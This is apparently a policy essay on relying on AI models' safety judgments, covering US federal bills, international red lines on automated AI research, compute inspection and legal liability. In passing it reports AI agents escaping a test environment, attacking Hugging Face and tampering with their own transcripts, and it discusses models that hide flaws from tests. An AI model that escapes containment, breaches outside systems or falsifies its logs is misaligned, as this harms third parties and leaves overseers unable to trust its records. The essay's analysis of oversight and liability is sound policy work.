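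The bill's sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. This is reasonable because a model released in one state is usually available in all of them, and there are too few reviewers to repeat the same audit for several governments. But the bill could leave a gap between state and federal rules, because it doesn't delay its override of state law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. The largest developers would not need a licensed reviewer until at least a year after the department had licensed one able to take on a client.

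The bill does not clearly rule out the shutdown power that California is considering. An emergency order is not a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report, and the clause making the Secretary's emergency power exclusive limits only federal officials. Developers would probably argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the federal system, and they might win.

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would give developers relief from state laws. By September 2026, the company was calling for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. It has an obvious interest in the outcome, because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty and compliance costs might deter newcomers. Its support is decent evidence that large developers could accept binding rules, but it doesn't show that any particular rule is strict enough.

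### Whether officials should have the power

The best argument for a public decision-maker is that it can compel developers to cooperate. METR saw and published only what Anthropic agreed to. An official with legal authority could demand the missing evidence and punish a refusal. A supporter of the kill switch bill, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, points out that no law guarantees developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. A government could also impose such requirements on every developer in its territory, including those that would never invite a reviewer.

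Officials are also accountable to people who bear the risk, at least within their own country. Voters can remove a president who appointed a bad regulator, but they can't dismiss a company's chief executive. Courts and legislatures can intervene before the next election. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of each emergency order within three days, and a developer could challenge a final order in court.

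A lack of expertise is a serious obstacle to government review. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* warns that the Commerce Department faces "immense institutional challenges" in carrying out the AI work the White House has assigned it. In 2025 CIO Dive reported concerns about NIST's capacity after proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff. But Britain's institute shows that a government can hire capable specialists. Officials also don't have to repeat every test. They could check that qualified people had examined the AI reviewer independently and seen all the evidence.

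Governments can also be too slow, though delay matters less when the decision is whether to defer to an AI, since the developer's staff can judge the successor in the meantime. In an emergency, a single official could act within hours. A sudden shutdown would disrupt customers who depend on the model, so the AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider milder measures, such as moving customers to an earlier version.

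Regulatory capture is a risk for any agency that oversees so few companies, as it was for the FAA. The American government also has its own reasons to approve trusting AI with safety decisions. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and that the country intends to win. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the president has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". The new force is supposed to keep America in the lead, and its leaders include a senior Pentagon official and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The AI Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to consult the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown.

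The FRONTIER Act excludes the federal government's own lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a dangerous military use might never justify an emergency order. Officials could also use their power against a company that refused to cooperate with the military. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its AI in classified settings, and that Anthropic is challenging the designation in court. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's procedure, but they could still retaliate on other grounds.

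Most of these objections are stronger against letting officials approve deference than against letting them refuse it. If a government eager to win a race never used a power to refuse, the public would be no worse off than it is now, unless the same law had also removed the states' power to act. An official approval could do more harm, because a developer could cite it whenever anyone questioned its judgment. A law could therefore require an independent reviewer to agree before a company defers to an AI system, and let officials block the deference but not approve it in the reviewer's place. Officials might still refuse for bad reasons, and courts would have to catch that, but the company could still release models that its own people had judged safe.

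## What limits on automating AI research could countries agree and check?

If American officials blocked the executive's plan, a developer in Shanghai could still adopt the same one. Since 2024, scientists, public figures and AI company employees have called for limits that would apply in several countries. Most of their proposals concern automated AI research rather than deference to AI, but the two are linked because people find it harder to judge a new AI system without AI help when earlier systems did more of the design work.

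### What the proposed red lines forbid

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and proposed five "red lines", things no AI system should be able to do. The first red line in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out systems that can copy or upgrade themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". That includes building a different system that is at least as capable, so a model that built its own successor unaided would cross the line.

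The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has more than 300 prominent signatories. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. No such agreement existed in early December. The organizers don't endorse any specific red line, but one of their examples is a ban on developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

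In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing down later but did not ask anyone to slow down now. thezvi reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Does human approval lift the ban? | Whose approval counts? |
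|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | AI systems able to copy or improve themselves, or create equally capable ones | Yes, if people also assist | Not specified |
| Global Call's example, 2025 | Developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves | Yes | Not specified |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Not specified |

The Beijing line is stricter than the Global Call's example because it requires "assistance", and a person who only signs a form has approved the work but hasn't assisted. The Global Call's example also adds "significantly", which allows small improvements, although a developer could make a large improvement through many small ones.

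Read literally, the Beijing line concerns what a system can do, whether or not it does it. An AI agent that has the password for starting training runs might cross the line without using the password. Inspectors could check this part fairly easily by reviewing the agents' permissions.

Neither proposal specifies who has to approve, so a junior engineer's approval might be enough. A later statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would require developers to show domestic authorities that their systems won't cross the red lines. But having to show officials that a system is safe isn't quite the same as needing their permission to train it.

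*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". The paper was written by researchers from Chinese and Western institutions after a two-day workshop with 20 experts. It recommends that developers thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems, even once AI agents do most of the work. It also recommends that developers not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems. Of all these proposals, this second recommendation comes closest to a rule about deference. Under it, the executive could not simply sign the current model's report, but she could defer to the model if she had good enough evidence that it was trustworthy.

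Some people who support these limits are also building the technology. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed both the Global Call and the July letter, while OpenAI is trying to automate AI research. The letter's explanation is that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. According to an early count that thezvi quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed. The letter is therefore better evidence of what some senior researchers think than of what most staff think.

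Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized the letter for "softpedaling". He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean either agents that break into other companies or machines that replace humanity. The vague wording probably attracted signatures, but negotiators would have to be more specific, because tools for slowing research by a few months would not be enough to stop it for years.

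### How fast research might accelerate

Pachocki also helped write the most detailed recent case for preparing limits, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Alan Chan, one of its two lead authors, also led the study of automation metrics described earlier. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. It focuses on better software because developers can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

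Their model describes how the quality of AI software, A, grows over time:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the amount of research labor, λ measures how much extra labor helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software provides more labor, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate keeps rising if r = λ/β is above 1 and gradually falls if r is below 1.

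Estimates for three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. On average λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. At that speed, an 83-day outside review, as long as METR's slowest in 2026, would span more than two years of progress at today's pace.

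The estimates are very uncertain: for two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have depended on more chips. The calculation leaves out possible shortages of computing power and data, tasks that AI can't do, and training runs that take months however good the research is. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They argue for preparing anyway, because normal policymaking would be too slow if an explosion began.

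The paper proposes that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research they have automated, and limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. Data center operators could prepare ways to pause particular research jobs without shutting down everything else. Countries could share incident reports, negotiate agreements and fund research on checking compliance. But the paper warns that governments could abuse these powers, for example by slowing research at every company except a favored one. It does not recommend a particular treaty or specify how fast AI research should be allowed to go.

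### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a much more specific proposal in July 2026. In its scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

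The blog Planned Obsolescence describes Plan A as an arms control deal. The two governments would jointly regulate the most advanced AI development, so each could take time over safety without fearing that the other was racing ahead. According to a summary by the blogger Buteau, AI research would become transparent, and many companies and countries could nearly catch up with the leaders. The aim is to prevent any country from breaking the deal by suddenly turning a large group of computers to building superintelligence.

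Letting others catch up is a clever part of the plan, because a secret head start is worth less when several rivals are close behind. It may also be the hardest part to negotiate, since Washington would prefer a freeze that kept everyone in their current positions and Beijing would prefer a deal that closed the gap. President Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

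Semafor reports that people who favor faster AI development have criticized the plan, dismissing the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The plan doesn't depend on that idea, since it has superintelligence arrive in 2040, and a delay could be worthwhile even if disaster were only possible. A better reason for doubt is that ten years is a long time to keep two rival governments committed, particularly when Americans would elect a president at least twice in that time.

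### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China are talking about AI but have not publicly agreed to limit it. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, they met in Washington in September and agreed to hold the next round of talks in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

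In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue had been established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". These exchanges could eventually cover deference, but they wouldn't oblige either country to follow the other's advice.

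Even the incident channel needs rules that don't exist yet. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

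Sam Altman and Dario Amodei took their concerns to the UN Security Council in September, the Associated Press reported. The council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them. An agreement would therefore need both governments' support, whether they negotiated it at the UN or directly.

Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, but his government has held back individual models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those measures restricted access to finished models, so they do not show that the government could or would restrict the research behind them, though they suggest that officials will accept some delay when they see a specific security threat.

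### What inspectors could see

Inspectors would probably start with chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and large numbers of them need buildings, cooling and electricity. A leading chip from 2023 can realistically perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. The chips would use around 40 megawatts, enough for roughly 30,000 American homes. Satellite images and electricity records could help inspectors find a site that large.

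However, power use doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's training records. If a developer secretly used 2% of its chips for a forbidden training run, inspectors who checked 150 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one used for that run. This works only if the developer can't tamper with the snapshots and the inspectors know where all the chips are.

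Automated research is much harder to find. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a day's work by one researcher corresponds to about 500,000. If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, the equivalent of 10,000 researchers would need only 0.05% of OpenAI's tokens. If they also used 0.05% of its chips, an inspector who checked 150 random chips would have about a 7% chance of picking one used for this research. Even then, the inspector would see a model writing text or code, much as it does for customers, and would have to read the output to know that it was AI research.

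The research agents would also need chips for experiments. If useful experiments have to be large, inspectors have a good chance of noticing them, and a shortage of chips may slow the research anyway. If small experiments are enough, an intelligence explosion is more likely and would be harder for inspectors to detect. Researchers don't yet know which is true, so nobody can say how well chip inspections would work in the case that matters most, an intelligence explosion.

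Better software would also make training harder to find. By one estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every 4.5 months. At that rate, after 18 months a developer could train a model as capable as the one in the example with about 1,800 chips instead of 29,000. Negotiators would have to keep lowering any threshold based on computing power, and inspectors would have to check many more sites.

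The company's internal records could fill some of the gaps. Logs can show which agent started an experiment, what it changed and whether a person approved. But a developer or its agents can delete or invent entries. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

Governments could also interview or survey technical employees to keep track of risks, as Clymer and colleagues suggest. A secret project is hard to hide when hundreds of people know about it, because any of them may talk. Automation weakens this check, since a project run by AI agents might need only a handful of people.

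### How a human approval rule would work

One fairly modest rule would require a named person to approve every large training run for a successor model that AI systems had designed. Before starting, the developer would file the person's name, the run's size and location, a description of what the AI systems had designed, and a list of the evidence the person had examined. It would also file a digital fingerprint of the training code, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the code but would not reveal the code.

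Inspectors would compare these filings with the activity at data centers. A large training run without a filing would break the rule. For a sample of the runs with filings, inspectors could rerun a small part of the training to confirm that the developer had trained the model it described. They could then ask the person who approved the run what the AI had changed, which results worried her and what would have made her refuse.

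The inspectors could be fairly confident that somebody had signed for every large run they found. They would be much less sure that she had made an informed decision, and a developer could exploit this in several ways without forging anything:

- It could credit the design to the engineer who typed the original request.
- It could keep retraining the current model in small steps and never start a run large enough to need approval.
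- It could have one person approve a year's training in advance.
- It could give her a reassuring summary written by the model that designed the successor.

Better drafting would close the first three gaps. The rule could cover every large run no matter who designed the model, add up the computing power used in successive updates, and make each approval expire after one run. The summary is harder to deal with because it raises the deference problem again. The executive would still have formal authority, but the model would have most of the real authority. A treaty could at least require that people check specified evidence themselves, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, and that they be tested on whether they reject flawed proposals.

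Careful approval would also take time. If a developer started 200 covered runs a year and the executive spent two hours on each, she would need 400 hours, about a fifth of a working year. If research sped up tenfold and the number of runs grew with it, the same reviews would take 4,000 hours, which is full-time work for two people. A company that size could easily provide two reviewers. But if each decision took two weeks of study instead of two hours, 2,000 runs would need about 80 people, and few companies have that many who understand a new model well enough. The rule would then either slow research down or become a formality.

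An executive who approves a training run accepts risks on behalf of people in other countries, so naming that executive would not settle whether they should be the one deciding. Governments could require an official's approval for the largest runs, or let other countries see the filing and object before training began. Letting other countries object would be more legitimate, but a rival could use objections to delay a competitor's work. A short deadline for objections and a requirement to support them with evidence would limit such delays.

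### Would a limit stop useful safety research?

Researchers who want safer AI also use AI systems to train better models. A new monitor that catches sabotage, or a more honest version of an existing model, could count as an AI system "of similar or greater abilities" under the Beijing statement. A complete ban on AI-designed systems might therefore stop some of the work that would make those systems trustworthy.

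This objection is strong against a flat ban but weak against an approval rule, which would only make safety researchers wait for permission. Exempting all safety research would be a mistake, because a method that makes a model better at following instructions may also make it better at AI research, and inspectors can't easily check a developer's motives. An exemption for small models, or for experiments on isolated computers, would be easier to enforce.

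Any delay could also postpone new medicines and other benefits, and the loss would grow if countries kept the limit in place for years. The loss would be much smaller under a rule that covered only the training of more capable models, since scientists could keep using the models they already have.

### Would rivals cheat?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals would be better off if both slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. A promise to slow down doesn't change this unless breaking it carries a penalty.

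Suppose a country would gain G from secret research if nobody noticed and lose L if others caught it, and let d be the chance of being caught. The country gains on average by cheating if (1 − d)G is greater than dL. If G is ten times L, inspectors need at least a 91% chance of catching the cheating to remove that average gain. If G and L are equal, 50% is enough. Letting rivals catch up, as in Plan A, could therefore help by reducing G, even though it does nothing to improve inspections.

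Earlier treaties offer evidence for both sides. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran an enormous weapons program for years. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles, but they also found that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Inspections can make cheating harder, but they work best on physical materials in known places, so they suit a large data center better than a few hundred agents doing research.

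Inspectors also have to catch a violation early enough for other countries to respond. If secret research could produce a decisive lead in three months, annual inspections would be nearly useless even if they found every violation. Continuous monitoring of large data centers would be much better, but governments would worry about exposing military work and trade secrets to each other.

Countries might cheat, which is a good reason not to rely on a ban on automated research that nobody can check. Cheating is a much weaker objection to an agreement on large training runs, because inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding those for now. The United States and China could begin by notifying each other of such runs and letting technical teams test monitoring equipment at a few civilian sites. This trial would show each country how much the other could hide, without requiring either to slow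 its research.

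## Who is liable when reliance on AI safety judgment causes harm?

Until countries agree on such limits, safety depends partly on developers' fear of having to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose the executive releases the successor because the current model judged it safe and an outside reviewer agreed. Two months later, an agent running on the successor breaks into hospital networks in San Diego and Lyon while carrying out a harmless task for a customer. In each city, a patient dies because doctors can't open her records. Both hospitals spend millions on repairs, and nearby clinics lose business.

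No court has ruled on a case in which relying on an AI's safety judgment caused harm. The victims would have to use rules that judges and legislators made for other products and professions, and their chances of winning would depend on whom they sued and where.

### The developer in an American court

The San Diego family's most obvious claim is negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her death. They can't sue the model that approved the release, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing.

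Whether relying on the model was reasonable would depend on what the company knew about it. The executive would have a decent defense if she could show that the model had caught 95% of planted faults and that her staff had repeated the important tests, but a poor one if she had signed only because earlier releases had caused no trouble. If AI reviewers became clearly better than human reviewers, a court might find a developer negligent for not using one.

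The developer couldn't excuse itself merely by showing that its competitors did the same. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Causation is a harder problem for the family. They would normally have to show that reasonable care would more likely than not have prevented the death. If careful human reviewers would have caught this kind of flaw 40% of the time, the family would probably lose even if the developer had been careless. If the same carelessness led to 100 such deaths, the developer might not have to pay for any of them, although careful review would have prevented about 40. The clinics would probably get nothing either, because American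 courts rarely let strangers recover purely financial losses through negligence claims.

Product liability can let victims recover damages without proving carelessness, but American courts haven't settled when an AI model counts as a product. Several pending cases may help settle this. The plaintiff in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) claims both strict liability for a defective design and negligence. Florida does the same in a suit that also names Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court agreed to coordinate several such suits, without ruling on their merits. These cases mostly concern what a chatbot told its users, whereas the San Diego patient never used the model.

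### Europe's new product rules

The Lyon family would be in a better position under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It is due to apply to products that companies first put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, even when a company provides it through the cloud, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. The family would have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people may rightly expect, and that the defect caused the death. They wouldn't have to show that a better review would have found the defect, so the 40% problem wouldn't arise.

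Once the family had made a plausible case, the court could order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer didn't comply, the court would presume that the product was defective. It would also presume a defect, or a causal link to the harm, if the family had shown that it was likely but technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. The developer could try to rebut any of these presumptions.

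The developer also has a defense if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that its own AI reviewer had found nothing wouldn't be enough, because the standard is objective. But the defense might protect the developer of a model that hid its flaws from every known test, which could be the most dangerous kind of model.

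The directive doesn't cover much of the other harm. Only individuals can claim, so the Lyon hospital would have to use other laws to recover its repair costs. It also excludes property and data that people use only for work. A developer is not liable if it shows that it neither put the product on the market nor first used it commercially in the EU. If the successor had instead escaped from a test in California, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the family might have no claim under the directive.

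Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes uneven progress in writing the directive into national law, with Germany well advanced and Spain at an early stage. German law goes further than the directive by also letting courts order third parties to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). These third parties could include a safety reviewer. But they can withhold trade secrets, and the court won't presume a defect because they refused.

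A second EU law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault by setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while a leading center-right member said the AI Act was enough. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that covers testing and development. That would fill a gap that reviving the old directive would fill only partly, because the directive would still require victims of a failed test to prove fault.

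Individual countries can act in the meantime. Italy has introduced its own disclosure rules, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a right to sue the liable party's insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. Italy has also made it a crime to omit mandatory human oversight of high-risk AI systems if the omission endangers life or public safety. That offense probably wouldn't apply to the executive, because no law requires a person to check the current model's safety report.

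### The outside reviewer

The EU directive makes manufacturers, importers and some other suppliers liable, but its list doesn't include safety reviewers. Victims would have to sue the reviewer under national law.

In California, they would face *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), in which the state's supreme court held that a financial auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client. That rule protects auditors from huge claims by investors they never dealt with. Courts are more sympathetic when someone suffers physical injury. Under American law, a company that agrees to do safety work that protects other people can be liable if it does the work carelessly and someone gets hurt because the client relied on it. In 1969 a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the magazine *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

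The San Diego family could therefore argue that the developer would not have released the successor without the reviewer's approval. Their argument would be strong if the reviewer had promised to judge whether the model was safe to release, and weak if it had reported only on specified tests. American law gives private safety auditors no general immunity. Reviewers can ask the developer to cover their legal costs, but victims can still sue the reviewers.

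A successful claim against a reviewer might not bring the victims much money. METR's $71 million in new commitments would cover little of the damage from a large disaster, and a nonprofit that could lose everything over one mistake might stop reviewing models. A sensible compromise would be to hold reviewers liable for gross carelessness, such as certifying tests they never ran, and cap what they pay for ordinary mistakes. The developer would remain liable for the remaining damages.

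### The directors

Directors usually owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so the families would find it hard to sue them. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf, but any damages go to the company. Under a doctrine Delaware's courts developed from the 1996 *Caremark* decision, shareholders who accuse directors of failing to oversee the company have to show bad faith, not just a bad decision. They can do this by showing that the board made no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or that it knowingly ignored warnings.

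Boeing's shareholders overcame this obstacle in 2021, though only at a stage where the judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. They alleged that before the 737 MAX crashes the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss it regularly and had no system for hearing about employees' safety complaints. The directors settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, and the victims' families received none of it.

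An AI developer's board would be in a similar position if nobody had told it that the company had stopped checking its AI reviewer's work. If the board had received a monthly summary, shareholders who sued would probably lose, even if an AI had written the summary. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers or on carefully chosen experts. The statute calls an expert a "person", which probably excludes a model, but an executive could present the model's conclusions as her own.

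In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers, like directors, have oversight duties, so shareholders might also sue executives. The threat of such suits may persuade a board to ask how the company reaches its safety judgments, but it gives the board little reason to insist on good answers.

### The state

If a federal agency had approved the executive's plan, a lawsuit by the families against the agency would probably fail. Congress allows many negligence claims against the US government, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected claims that the FAA had carelessly certified aircraft, because the agency's choice to spot-check manufacturers' work was such a judgment.

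The government has less protection when officials break a specific rule. In 1988 the Court let the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine pursue a claim that officials had licensed the vaccine without first obtaining the required test data. If a statute told officials to confirm that certain tests on an AI model had been repeated, victims might have a claim when officials skipped that step. Their claim would be much weaker if the statute only told officials to use their judgment. Neither kind of statute would help the Lyon family, because Congress excluded claims that arise in foreign countries.

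### California's case against OpenAI

A state can also sue. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first state lawsuit specifically about the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants.

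California accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards and letting its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. It also argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it endangers a large part of the public. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents.

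California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and return money or property it acquired unfairly. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two companies, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading statements as violations instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants.

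OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The tugboat case shows why pointing to other developers with the same problem is a weak defense, though it may be a good argument for investigating them too. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

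The nuisance claim is uncertain, since California's courts have accepted such claims against makers of lead paint but Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021. The claim about misleading statements applies more directly to deference. A developer that told the public its experts had judged a model safe, when they had only passed on an AI's conclusion, could face a similar claim even if the model never hurt anyone.

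### When nobody seems to be at fault

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may act in ways neither could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame either. Deference to AI could widen this gap if the executive followed a model with a good record and the reviewer did what its contract required, since the model can't be held to account.

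As Matthias argues, the executive may not deserve blame for a flaw she could not have foreseen, but she could foresee that the model would sometimes be wrong, and she chose to rely on it. A zoo can't predict which day a tiger will escape, but the common law makes it pay for the harm even if it was careful. The law can also decide who pays for an AI system's mistakes without deciding that anyone deserves blame. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects talk of rogue AI. He blames the attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

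Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents involving automated systems, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. She found that people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. Like a car's crumple zone absorbing an impact, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it.

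In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said she had been watching a show on her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had put her alone in a car that rarely needed her to intervene, and had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software was driving.

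Rules that require a named person to approve each release could create the same problem. If a developer gives an employee an hour to approve a 200-page report that an AI wrote, her signature mainly gives others someone to blame. A court should also ask who set the deadline, who decided how many reviewers to hire, and whether she could have refused without losing her job.

### Why the threat of paying may be too weak

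A developer's limited ability to pay damages can make a dangerous release profitable and can make a worthwhile safety review look too expensive. Suppose a developer could pay at most $500 billion. Before relying on its AI reviewer, it could buy an independent human review for $80 million, which would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that the successor causes $1 trillion in harm.

If an $80 million review reduces the chance of a $1 trillion harm by 1 in 10,000, it is worth $100 million to society, which is more than it costs. But the developer could lose at most $500 billion in court, so the review reduces its expected liability by only $50 million. If the developer cares only about money, it will skip the review unless its liability could exceed $800 billion.

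The developer's managers might pay for the human review anyway to protect their reputations, or because they don't want to cause a disaster. But the calculation also assumes that they know the true risk, and the company relies on the AI to estimate it. If the AI reviewer underestimated the chance of disaster as 1 in 100,000, the human review would seem to be worth only $10 million, and the managers would skip it despite the threat of liability, even if the company could pay for all the damage.

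The table shows how several remedies would change the developer's decision if it knew the true risk. Each of the last three rows adds one remedy to ordinary liability.

| Rule | What the review saves the developer | Does it buy the $80 million review? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, and victims always win | $50 million | No |
| Liability, but victims win half the time | $25 million | No |
| A $5 billion penalty for a near miss | $100 million | Yes |
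| Insurance for the next $500 billion of harm | $100 million | Yes |
| A safe harbor worth $40 million | $90 million | Yes |

### Strict liability

Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm whether or not the developer was careless. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI warrants strict liability because it poses some risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can fully remove. American courts already apply strict liability to blasting with explosives on similar grounds.

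In the hypothetical, strict liability could at best move the developer from the second row of the table to the first. Skipping an $80 million precaution that prevents $100 million of expected harm would probably count as negligence anyway, so strict liability would mainly spare victims from having to prove negligence. The developer still couldn't pay more than $500 billion.

Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Legislators could reduce both risks by applying strict liability only to the largest developers, and only to harm from models that they released or tested without an independent human judgment of safety. A company that saved money by deferring to AI would then bear more of the risk of doing so.

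### Penalties for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages in smaller AI accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The developer would then pay for part of the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money to do so.

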